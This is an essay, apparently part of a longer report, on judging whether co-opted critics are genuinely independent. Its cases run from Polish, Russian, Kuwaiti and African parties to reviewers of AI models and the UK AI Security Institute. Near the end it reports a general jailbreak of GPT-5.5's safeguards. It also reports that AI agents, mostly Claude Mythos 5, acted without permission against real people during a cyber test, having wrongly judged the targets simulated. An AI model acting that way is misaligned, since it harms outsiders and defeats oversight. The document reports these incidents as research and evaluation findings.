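For forty years Poland's United People's Party and Democratic Party failed nearly every test. The communists had taken control of older peasant and democratic groups in the 1940s and turned them into satellites with a fixed share of seats on a joint list. The satellites held some ministries, so they would not even count as opposition under V-Dem's definition. Their deputies very rarely rebelled. Hanna Suchocka of the Democratic Party did so in 1982, ten years before she became prime minister, when she voted against the law that outlawed the trade union Solidarity.

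In early 1989 Poland's communists, facing strikes and a failing economy, agreed to a partly free election. They reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for themselves and their allies and let Solidarity compete for the other 161. Solidarity won all of them in June. The communists had 173 seats and needed 231 for a majority, so they depended on allies who had obeyed them until then.

General Czesław Kiszczak, the communists' choice for prime minister, tried to form a government in August. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, then offered a coalition to the two satellite parties, which had 103 seats between them, and they accepted. On 24 August parliament elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the first non-communist to lead a government in the Soviet bloc since the 1940s, though the communists kept the defence and interior ministries.

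The tests had correctly classified these parties as dependent, and the parties had behaved accordingly. But the election made it doubtful that the communists could keep guaranteeing anyone's seats, and Moscow no longer seemed willing to use force to keep them in power. The self-interest that had kept the satellite parties loyal for decades now gave them a reason to leave, and nobody could have learned this by studying their voting records.

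The two satellite parties' seats, members and local branches also mattered, because a party that existed only on paper could have changed sides without anyone noticing. The communists had maintained these parties to reach people who would never join a communist party, and had given the satellites 103 votes that turned out to be decisive.

### Russian deputies who joined the protests

A Just Russia, which the Kremlin had helped to create, also acted more independently than its origins suggested. Some of its deputies joined the street protests that began in December 2011 and fought the government in parliament. In June 2012 they proposed hundreds of amendments to a bill that sharply raised fines for protesters, and held up the vote until late in the evening. That September the Duma stripped Gennady Gudkov, one of the party's deputies, of his seat over alleged business activities. Most Communists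 and most deputies from A Just Russia voted against his removal.

Six months later his party expelled him and his son. Ryzhkov (2013), in *Putin's Vertical Duma*, wrote that the expulsions ended any illusions about the licensed parties. Shortly before, all three had joined United Russia in a street rally for a law that banned Americans from adopting Russian orphans. He also listed their rewards: the parties in the Duma had received a 250 per cent increase in federal funding, a Liberal Democrat had become governor of the Smolensk region, and a member of A Just Russia had become acting governor of another.

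Ryzhkov, who led a rival party that the Kremlin kept out of the Duma, called the licensed parties cogs of different colours in one machine. That description fits A Just Russia in March 2013, when it expelled dissenters, better than in June 2012, when its deputies held up a bill for a whole day. It seems more likely that the party had several factions and that its leaders tolerated the rebels while the protests looked strong, then dropped them when the government regained control. The expulsions did not remove every dissenter. In March 2014 Ilya Ponomarev, elected on A Just Russia's list, cast the only vote in the Duma against annexing Crimea.

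### Punished for winning

Russia's regional elections make it easier to observe whether a party tries to win, because licensed parties have at least some chance in them. Since 2012 a candidate for governor has needed signatures from between 5 and 10 per cent of local councillors, spread over three quarters of the region's towns and districts. United Russia controls most councils, so in practice most candidates need its permission. Turovsky examined 64 of these elections held between 2012 and 2015. In them, 292 candidates reached the ballot and stayed on it, while 185 other party nominees dropped out or failed to register.

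By this measure, almost everyone on the ballot had the ruling party's permission to stand, including Alexei Navalny. When he ran for mayor of Moscow in 2013, United Russia gave him some of the signatures he needed because the authorities wanted the contest to look legitimate. He took about 27 per cent of the vote. It would have been badly wrong to class him as tame because the ruling party let him stand.

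Deals not to compete are better evidence. In three regions A Just Russia put up no candidate for governor, and the governors then chose Duma deputies from the party to represent their regions in the upper house. In Orenburg the Liberal Democrats withdrew a candidate whom the Communists and A Just Russia were also backing, and they too got a seat in the upper house. The withdrawal ended what Turovsky calls the only attempt to unite the opposition against a governor. He considers these trades more rational than running and losing. They probably were, but in each case a party gave up its challenge and received something from the governor it would have challenged.

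In the autumn of 2018 several candidates won without really trying. *Kremlin Scapegoat* (Pertsev, 2019) describes how Vladimir Sipyagin, a Liberal Democrat whom the authorities had approved as an opponent in the Vladimir region, left the region during the second-round campaign as a precaution. In Khabarovsk another Liberal Democrat, Sergei Furgal, used posters with only his name and photograph. Voters angry with United Russia elected both men, and in Khakassia they elected a Communist, Valentin Konovalov.

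The Kremlin treated these accidents as disloyalty. Its media accused Konovalov of dodging the draft. Pavel Grudinin, the Communist candidate for president that year, had barely criticised Putin, but the authorities later refused to let him take a vacant seat in the Duma. Under the new deal, as Pertsev described it, a licensed party was expected to play by the old rules and would be punished if it happened to win. He thought this would make loyalty less attractive, and the Liberal Democrats had already refused to vote for a bill to create a "sovereign internet".

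Furgal had not campaigned, but he then became popular in office and a serious local rival to the Kremlin. In July 2020 police arrested him on charges of organising murders some fifteen years earlier, and tens of thousands of people marched in Khabarovsk week after week. His party accepted the Kremlin's choice of a replacement, another Liberal Democrat. A court sentenced Furgal to 22 years in prison in 2023.

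Some of these men had done what the Kremlin asked but had the bad luck to win. Turovsky adds that the rules are often vague and that different groups within the elite may read them differently, so an opposition politician who wins a local election can't know whether to expect a reward or a criminal case. Most respond by becoming more careful.

### The war in Ukraine and the 2026 election

In 2018 all three licensed opposition parties in the Duma voted against raising the pension age, which the government badly wanted. United Russia, the ruling party, had enough seats to pass the law alone, so their opposition pleased their voters and did the government little harm. The same parties supported the government on the war in Ukraine.

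In February 2022 the Communists drafted the appeal asking Putin to recognise the two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. A week later no deputy voted against the treaties with those regions. The parties in the Duma supported the invasion that followed. Three Communist deputies criticised it publicly, and one, Mikhail Matveyev, said he had voted for peace and not for the bombing of Kyiv. When a Communist in the Primorye regional assembly called for Russian troops to withdraw that May, the party's regional leader condemned him.

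Yabloko, a small liberal party with no seats in the Duma, opposed the war. Like the other parties, it was legally registered and officials could have banned it, but it called for a ceasefire even as the authorities prosecuted its politicians. Registration therefore doesn't explain which parties spoke out. Some of the difference may come from the other parties having seats and money to lose, and some may come from belief. The Communists had wanted Russia to recognise the two regions since 2014, so their vote for recognition was not an act of obedience.

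The Communists faced prosecutions in Altai Krai before the Duma election of September 2026, even though they supported the war. The prosecutions alone might suggest that the party had become dangerous. The party was also willing to run a cosmonaut in Irkutsk over its own popular politicians, which suggests that it was still trying to please the Kremlin. Both can be true, because a tame party's leaders and its more popular local members may want different things.

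### What Kuwaiti votes reveal

Votes are difficult to interpret, even though they look like the strongest evidence. Parliamentary records rarely show what the ruler wanted and never show what a deputy got for agreeing.

Kuwait solves the first problem because its cabinet ministers, whom the emir appoints and can replace at any time, vote in the National Assembly alongside the 50 elected members. In *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, Daniel Tavana and Erin York therefore took the ministers' vote as the regime's position, and counted an elected member as cooperating when he voted the same way. Ministers split between yes and no in only five of the 2,693 final votes between 1963 and 2016, all five in 1963.

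Elected members showed some independence, although they voted with the ministers 92 per cent of the time. Twenty-six laws passed even though the ministers opposed them, and a quarter of votes drew substantial opposition. The data cover only laws that passed, because the speaker seldom puts a bill to a final vote if it might fail. They omit bills that the members blocked earlier, so resistance was probably higher than these figures suggest.

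Tavana and York then looked for two kinds of inducement. Private benefits are mostly secret, though in 2011 a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that someone had paid 17 million dinars (about $61 million) into a member's bank account. They used oil income as a stand-in, reasoning that a richer regime has more to hand out. When oil revenue was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number typically varies), cooperation was 2.3 percentage points higher.

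The study used cabinet posts to measure policy concessions. Kuwait has no formal parties, but Islamist, liberal and other groups compete in elections much as parties do, and the emir sometimes appoints ministers from them. Each additional minister from a member's own group raised his cooperation by 1.6 points, or by 5.3 points if the minister's department covered the subject of the bill. The minister's presence in the chamber for the vote made no difference, which suggests that his influence came from shaping the bill beforehand and not from watching how his colleagues voted.

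A vote won through a concession is different from one bought with money, because the government has also given something up. In 1996 Islamist members of parliament worked with the cabinet to end mixed classes at Kuwait University, after the government had repeatedly resisted segregation. Someone who saw only the final vote would count the Islamists as cooperating, although the government was the side that had changed its mind.

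Members of the ideological groups were also less sensitive to oil income. When revenue rose, their cooperation increased less than half as much as other members' did. This fits the idea that people who enter politics for a cause are harder to buy. But oil income is an indirect measure because it also pays for popular spending, so some members may have cooperated in good years because their voters were content. The study controlled for inflation to reduce this problem, but that probably doesn't remove it.

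Even 92 per cent did not satisfy the emir, who dissolved the assembly in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

### Why activists make a party harder to buy

After Togo's disputed presidential election of 2010, Gilchrist Olympio, who led the main opposition party, accepted several cabinet posts from the president. Thousands of his members demonstrated against him with signs that read "Down with the Traitors". Buckles argues that this kind of anger makes some parties resist co-optation. Activists organise protests, so a leader who depends on them is a threat that the government has reason to co-opt. But activists hate deals with the government, so the leader may lose their support if he accepts one.

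Buckles models this as a repeated bargaining game between a ruler and an opposition leader. In each round the ruler has spoils worth 1 and offers the leader a share, x. If the leader refuses and mobilises his supporters, he wins a share z at a cost c, and his party survives to the next round with probability a, which represents the strength of its activist base. If he accepts, the activists desert him, so his party survives with probability 1 − a. His discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much he values the next round compared with this one.

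Over all future rounds, fighting is worth (z − c) / (1 − da) to him, and cooperating is worth x / (1 − d + da). He accepts only if cooperating is worth at least as much. The smallest share he will take is therefore:

x = (z − c)(1 − d + da) / (1 − da)

Suppose fighting would bring the opposition leader 0.4 of the spoils after costs, and d is 0.9. If his activist base is weak (a = 0.2), he will settle for about 14 per cent of the spoils. If it is middling (a = 0.5), he will want 40 per cent. If it is strong (a = 0.8), he would need 117 per cent, so there is no deal because the ruler doesn't have that much to give.

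To test the argument, Buckles collected data on opposition parties in African dictatorships from 1990 to 2014. These parties held cabinet posts in 296 of 1,741 cases, counting each party once per year. Parties with a strong organisation were about 10 per cent less likely to accept a post. Rulers gave posts to tiny parties almost as readily as to large ones, so a party's size is a poor guide to whether it has made a deal.

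The evidence is suggestive at best. Buckles did not count activists to measure a party's organisation. He counted it as strong if reference books listed a street address for its headquarters, or some other address along with a phone number, email or website. He also could not observe offers that parties refused, so he used a statistical model to estimate whether a party without a post had refused one or never received an offer. Cameroon's Social Democratic Front turned down significant cabinet posts and went on protesting, but most refusals happen in private.

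His most surprising result is that parties outside the cabinet organised protests in 5.5 per cent of cases and parties inside it in 4 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Most parties never protested whether they had a post or not, perhaps because they feared repression or had received hidden favours. Whether a party holds a cabinet post is therefore weak evidence of whether it has stopped challenging the government.

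Buckles also points out that co-opted parties often return to genuine opposition, and that genuine ones sometimes become co-opted. In Togo, many members of Olympio's party refused to go along with him, and the quarrel split the party.

### Which tests predicted behaviour

A handful of hard cases can't give a success rate, but some of the eight questions clearly did better than others. The questions about founding and registration did worst, because they would have classed Navalny's Moscow campaign as tame and missed the difference between Yabloko and the Communists. The ruler's reaction was nearly as misleading, because the Kremlin punished people for accidental wins. Money and posts were informative mainly when someone could link them to a particular act, as with the upper-house seats parties received after standing aside.

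The best guide to what a party would do next was how it voted on the issues the ruler cared about most. This test works only if the vote could hurt the ruler, which rules out the pensions vote, since United Russia was always going to win it. Observers also have to check whether the party changed the law before voting for it. In Kuwait, some of the most effective members would otherwise have looked obedient.

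Answering the eight questions would not have shown when the defection in Poland would happen. It would have helped to ask also whether the ruler could still deliver rewards and carry out threats, and whether a party's leaders had anyone else to answer to, such as activists, voters or a possible new partner. The answers to these two questions can change within a few months, as they did in Poland between June and August 1989, while a party's founders, licence and voting record stay the same.

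## What a dependent critic's approval or objection is worth

Suppose two panels review the same AI model and both report, in identical words, that they found no serious flaw. The first panel tested the model for a month and would have published a warning if it had found a serious flaw. The second would have reported the same thing about any model the developer sent it. A reader who knows this learns something about the model only from the first report, even though both may be true.

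A reviewer's verdict is informative only if different facts would have led to a different verdict. Few reviewers are as useless as the second panel, because most would object to something. The value of their approval depends on what they would object to and how often.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a reviewer's approval it comes to this:

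chance of a flaw after approval = flawed models the reviewer approves ÷ all models the reviewer approves

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models have a serious flaw, so a reader who knows nothing else about a model should put its chance of having one at 20%. Reviewer A objects to 80% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. It therefore objects to 160 flawed and 40 sound models, and approves 40 flawed and 760 sound ones. Its approval lowers the chance of a flaw to 5% (40 in 800), and its objection raises it to 80% (160 in 200).

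Reviewer B depends on the developer and rarely objects. Out of 1,000 models, 200 of them flawed, it objects to 10% of the flawed models (20) and 0.5% of the sound ones (4). It approves the other 976, of which 180 are flawed, so its approval lowers the chance that a model is flawed only from 20% to 18.4%. Its objection raises that chance to 83.3% (20 in 24).

So B's approval is very weak evidence that a model is sound, while B's objection is slightly stronger evidence of a flaw than A's. B is 20 times as likely to object to a flawed model as to a sound one, and A is 16 times as likely. But B objects so rarely that it lets through 180 of the 200 flawed models, compared with 40 for A.

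Now suppose that A works as before, but half of its objections never reach the public, perhaps because its contract lets the developer remove them. Readers who hear no objection assume that A approved. The public now hears no objection to 120 flawed models and 780 sound ones, so the actual chance that one of these models is flawed is 13.3%. Readers who don't know about the suppression still think it is 5%.

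If the developer suppresses objections at random, those that get through are as reliable as before. It could do more damage by choosing which ones to suppress. If it suppressed 80 of the 160 correct objections and none of the 40 mistaken ones, a third of A's published objections would be wrong, and A would look like an alarmist.

These numbers are invented, and outsiders seldom know the real ones, but they can learn a little from a reviewer's record. If a reader thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be like A or like B, and then sees it approve ten models in a row, the reader should be 88% sure that it is like B, because A would approve all ten about 11% of the time and B about 78% of the time. A developer might present the same ten reports as proof that its models are safe. It could be right that they are safe, since even A would seldom object if serious flaws were much rarer than one in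 five.

### When a biased adviser is more useful

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational decision maker may do best to take advice from people who already lean his way. His argument didn't depend on biased advice being easier to get or more pleasant to hear.

Reviewer C shows how it can be true. C sees the same evidence as A but needs it to be much stronger before objecting. If the strength of the evidence follows the usual bell curves, and C wrongly objects as rarely as B does, C will still object to about 46% of flawed models.

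| Reviewer | Objects to flawed models | Objects to sound models | Chance of a flaw after approval | Chance of a flaw after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 0.5% | 18.4% | 83.3% |
| C | 46% | 0.5% | 12% | 96% |

An executive eager to release a model might hold it back only if he thought the chance of a serious flaw was above 90%. After an objection from A, he puts the chance at 80% and releases the model. After an objection from C, he puts it at 96% and holds the model back. C is the only one of the three who can change his mind. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the same idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives leaders a warning that a neutral adviser cannot.

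A cautious official who would allow a release only if the chance were below 10% needs a different reviewer. A's approval would satisfy her, but C's would not, and she would refuse permission whatever B said.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) explain in *Media Bias in the Marketplace* the general principle that someone who acts on yes-or-no advice in effect hands over the decision, and so wants an adviser who would decide as he would if he saw all the evidence. Calvert's result therefore gives developers a reason to listen to sympathetic reviewers, but it gives the public a reason only if the public is as keen on the release as the developer is.

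Calvert's argument requires an adviser who examines the evidence and would object if it were strong enough. B doesn't meet this condition. If B were only reluctant to object, it would still object to 46% of flawed models, as C does. It objects to 10%, so it must also be examining the evidence less thoroughly or hiding what it finds. Gentzkow and colleagues make a related distinction between filtering, such as C's high threshold for objecting, and distortion, which includes false reports and needless omissions. Filtering can suit some readers better than neutral reporting, but distortion never gives a rational reader more information than the truth and often gives less.

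The decision maker must also know which way the adviser leans. American voters seem to know this about their newspapers. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) compared newspaper readers before and after their paper endorsed a candidate, using surveys of about 32,000 people from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns. They estimated that the *New York Times* had a 90% chance of backing the Democrat in 2000, and that its endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers. Surprising endorsements by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3%. The finding was weaker in some checks, such as when they judged a paper's leaning by the people in its area instead of its actual readers. Newspaper readers have also had decades to learn their paper's leaning, while most reviewers of frontier AI have existed for only a few years.

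A developer may want a reviewer to persuade others as well as to inform it, and Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997) shows that the two aims can require different people. In their model, a policy maker favours a project but needs the approval of a sceptical parliament. Suppose the project is worth 0.4 plus an unknown amount between −1 and 1 to the policy maker, and −0.45 plus the same unknown amount to the deciding member of parliament. An adviser who shares the policy maker's enthusiasm says yes whenever the unknown amount is above −0.4. Its average after a yes is 0.3, less than the 0.45 needed to convince the sceptic. An adviser with no leaning says yes only when the amount is above zero, so the average rises to 0.5 and the sceptic agrees. However, the policy maker loses some projects that he would have liked. By the same reasoning, a developer that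 needs to reassure sceptics should hire a reviewer more sceptical than itself.

### Advice that costs nothing to give

Letterie and Swank point out that Calvert's adviser doesn't plan his words around how the listener will react. A reviewer with something at stake probably would. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models this case. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing to send the message and the receiver cannot check it.

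Suppose a reviewer knows how safe a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The government wants to trust each model according to its true score, but the reviewer wants the government to treat every model as 10 points safer than it is. The reviewer would not keep reporting exact scores honestly, because if the government believed every report, the reviewer would report 60 for a model that scored 50. Once the government learned to subtract 10, the reviewer would have a reason to add 20.

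The reviewer can credibly say only whether the score is below or above 30. The government treats "below 30" as 15 and "above 30" as 65, the averages of the two ranges. If a model scores exactly 30, the reviewer wants the government to act as if the score were 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The reviewer therefore prefers 15 for any lower score and 65 for any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

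With a leaning of 5 points, the reviewer could credibly report one of three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47. With a leaning of 25 points or more, its reports would give the government no information. Crawford and Sobel proved a general version of this result. In their version, the sender reports only a range, and under some further assumptions, communication improves as the two sides' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in part of the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

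In the example, the ranges are narrower at the unsafe end, so bad news from a reviewer who leans towards the developer is more precise than good news. Reviewer B's reports follow much the same pattern.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* cover a more extreme case, in which the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are. Its messages can still be informative, but only if it doesn't care which one it sends. A reviewer that wants only its next contract, and would lose that contract by objecting, does care, so its report carries no information, like the second panel's.

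But real reviewers can also show evidence, such as a transcript of a chatbot explaining how to grow a pathogen. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In the simplest of these, readers treat silence as bad news, so anyone with decent results has a reason to publish them. But this depends on readers knowing that there are results to publish. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Anderson and McLaren in which media firms can mislead even rational readers by withholding news, because readers cannot tell whether a firm hid something or had nothing to report.

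Crawford and Sobel also assumed a single expert, but a government can ask several reviewers. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) found that consulting two experts never helps if they lean the same way and always helps if they lean in opposite directions, unless both are extremists. In the model, a second reviewer who depends on the same developer adds nothing, so the government would do better to ask a moderate critic of the company. A second dependent reviewer could still help in AI testing, because the model assumes that both experts already know the relevant fact, while two real testing teams might find different flaws even if they were equally friendly to the developer.

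Laboratory evidence also suggests that disagreement between experts helps more than cheap-talk theory predicts. *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* reports experiments in which participants acting as jurors made better decisions when experts competed to persuade them.

A government might instead have to choose between a reviewer who shares its aims, such as its own institute, and one who knows more, such as a team housed at the developer. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) show in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that consulting both can backfire. In their model, a leader sometimes has to exclude the loyal adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the better-informed adviser becomes too biased, the leader does better to drop him.

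### Whether assigned dissent works

A developer that cannot find a sincere critic, or does not want one, could appoint somebody to argue against it. From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church had an official, known as the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, and colleagues at Berkeley tested the use of a devil's advocate, and she describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four decided how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, but the experimenters had written all the messages they received. The participants all favoured a low award, below $150,000. In some groups all the messages agreed, and in others one person argued for a high award, always with the same arguments.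 Some participants who read those arguments believed they were the person's real opinion, and the rest knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held and seemed reassured by the exercise.

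One possible explanation is that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate. Participants didn't know whether the first advocate agreed with what she was arguing, knew that the second disagreed with it, and knew that the third believed it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with the same script in every version, and then each person listed as many solutions as possible. People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced an advocate, and the kind of advocate made no difference.

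Bayes' rule explains part of this. A devil's advocate would have objected whatever she thought, so the fact that she objects is no more informative than the approval of a panel that approves everything. But Bayes' rule can't explain the result for the third advocate. Everyone knew she meant what she said, and she made the same arguments as the sincere dissenter, yet being asked to make them removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone playing a role differently, partly because they have no hope of changing her mind.

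These experiments counted thoughts and solutions but didn't show whether anyone reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) came closer in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, a study of 135 groups of three. They found that real differences between members' initial preferences improved the quality of the group's decision.

Older research was more favorable to assigned critics. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier studies had found groups performed better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on experts and had no conflict. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a rival plan. This is compatible with most of Nemeth's findings, since an assigned critic could be worse than a sincere one and still better than none.

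Later experiments mostly support that ranking. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports on groups that kept putting money into a losing option. They invested less when members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore be most useful where some people already have doubts, because the role gives those people a chance to speak up.

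The effort a critic puts into the role probably matters too. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong, and then answering questions about it, comes close to sincere dissent.

This is more worrying for advisory boards than for red-teamers. Red-teamers are also assigned critics, but whether they can break a model depends on the model and their skill, and hardly at all on whether they were worried about it beforehand. If they succeed, other people can repeat the attack. An advisory board mostly offers opinions, and if its members were appointed to be critical, executives may listen politely and come away more confident.

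### Informing the public and restraining the developer

After the Church abolished the old post of devil's advocate, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. His dissent was sincere, and Nemeth suspects that it improved the scrutiny of the evidence. But the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant and made her a saint in 2016.

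A reviewer of an AI model can also be right, and believed, without having any effect. Suppose the executive's company would gain $9 million from releasing a model and lose $10 million if the model turned out to be flawed. He would then hold it back only if the chance of a flaw were above 90%. After A's objection he puts that chance at 80%, which makes the expected loss $8 million, so he releases the model. If a regulator would add a $20 million fine for releasing a flawed model, the possible loss becomes $30 million and his threshold falls to 30%. The same objection is now enough for him to hold the model back, even though he has learned nothing new about it.

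A reviewer can also restrain a developer without informing the public. Suppose A raises its objections privately, the developer repairs all 160 flawed models that A has caught, and A then approves everything. The public sees 1,000 clean reports, although 40 of the models are flawed. A panel that approved everything without looking would also produce 1,000 clean reports, but 200 of the models would be flawed. To tell A from that panel, the public would need a record of what A had objected to and what the developer had changed. Kuwait's Islamist deputies similarly looked obedient because they had won their concession before the vote.

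## Reviewers appointed by governments or by the companies

A government or developer that sets up a reviewer usually also decides who runs it. Critics of this arrangement argue that an appointee can't check his appointer, and their argument has three premises:

- Appointers choose people they expect to be sympathetic.
- Appointees want to keep their posts or win the next one.
- Publishing serious criticism puts those posts at risk.

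If governments or companies appoint reviewers who sympathise with the developer or fear losing their posts, those reviewers will withhold serious criticism or have none to withhold. Job security helps a sceptic on a short contract, who may otherwise keep quiet to protect his income, but a reviewer who admires the developer may go easy on it even if nobody can dismiss him.

Appointment rules can weaken all three premises. If outsiders nominate the candidates, the appointer has less chance to pick a friend. A single fixed term removes the hope of reappointment, though not the hope of a good job afterwards. If reviewers can be removed only for cause, the appointer must show misconduct or incapacity before dismissing one. Scientists also have their reputations to protect, since one who hides a fault may lose the respect of other scientists.

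Suppose a reviewer values his post at 100 and has a 50% chance of losing it if he publishes a serious fault. His expected loss from publishing is 50. If he stays silent, there is a 10% chance that people later learn he knew, which would damage his reputation by 300. His expected loss from silence is only 30, so he keeps quiet. A rule that cut the chance of dismissal to 10% would reduce his expected loss from publishing to 10, and he would publish. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would also lead him to publish, even with his job as insecure as before, because his expected loss from silence would rise to 60.

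### Judges, auditors and inspectors general

US federal judges are the best counterexample to the argument. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and nobody can cut their pay. In July 1974 the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to order President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes of his White House conversations. Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices. He resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

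Life tenure does not stop governments from choosing sympathetic people, however. Presidents look for judges whose views they like, and judges appointed by Republicans and Democrats tend to vote differently in contested cases. A government that appointed only AI enthusiasts as reviewers could get lenient reviews even if their jobs were fully protected.

Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits central government, is protected on both counts. The prime minister can propose a candidate to the House of Commons only with the agreement of the chair of its Public Accounts Committee, who by custom belongs to the opposition. The auditor serves a non-renewable ten-year term and can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it.

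US inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, have much weaker protection. The president appoints those at the largest agencies and can remove them, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. They have published damaging reports about their own agencies since the late 1970s, so even appointees with weak protection can be real critics.

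On 24 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". It gave Congress neither the notice nor the detailed reasons that the law requires. Trump had appointed several of them in his first term. In February he also dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after Martin's office warned that cuts had left the agency barely able to oversee $8.2 billion in unspent aid. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that September that the January dismissals broke the law. She did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give Congress notice and dismiss them again a month later.

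The notice rule had worked mainly by making dismissals politically awkward, and it failed once a president didn't mind that. Stronger protection may be hard to get in the United States, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president remove the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for cause.

### Independent of developers, or of the government?

A government reviewer can be independent of developers but not of its own government. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need a developer's fees, but ministers may be able to replace its head, change its task or close it. This matters because governments want investment, tax revenue and military technology as well as safe AI, and sometimes they are feuding with a particular company.

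A reviewer who depends on a government might therefore be too soft on a developer the government favours, or too hard on one it dislikes. A harsh report doesn't prove that the reviewer is independent unless the government would have preferred a mild one.

The two best-known national institutes have similar legal positions but very different recent histories.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
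|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Administrative decision; part of a government department | Administrative decision; part of a Commerce Department agency |
| Who appoints the head | The government | The Commerce Department |
| Must developers submit models? | No | No |
| Main adverse findings made public | Weak safeguards in GPT-5.5; unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 | Security weaknesses and censorship in Chinese models |

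### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the institute in 2023 out of a taskforce whose chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It is now a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could redirect it without new legislation.

The same department has reasons to keep developers happy. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, partly in the hope of using their models in public services. The institute also has direct ties to companies it tests. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are providing computing power for the Alignment Project, a research fund the institute runs. One of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's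 board.

Despite these ties, the institute found a serious fault in an OpenAI model. In April 2026 it tested GPT-5.5, which it judged the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI planned to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts found a general way around those safeguards in six hours.

OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, and that no developer should make the final decision on releasing such a model. It acknowledged that the new safeguards might be good.

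In this case, the institute did much of what a genuine check should do. It found a serious fault, the public heard about it, and the developer changed its product. But it couldn't require a second test or delay the release, and better job security for its staff would not have given it either power.

UK AISI's first report on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, concerned the institute's own failure. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and disclosed it a week later. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and accounted for nine of the ten incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*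 (2026). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had tested Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards.

In October the institute published a fuller study of why the model had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could easily excuse the behaviour by arguing that its model would have behaved better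 if it had known the people were real.

This is good evidence that the institute will publish bad news about a leading developer, but the institute also had its own reasons to publish. Outsiders had been affected, so the incident would have been hard to hide. An explanation that concentrates on the model also takes some attention away from the people who gave it internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) did acknowledge both the model's behaviour and the institute's security, and described improvements to that security as essential however well models behave.

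The GPT-5.5 finding is stronger evidence because no emergency prompted it. Neither case tests the institute's independence from ministers, since neither finding embarrassed the government much. A harder test would be finding a serious fault in a model that a minister had just announced for use in British hospitals.

### CAISI and the White House

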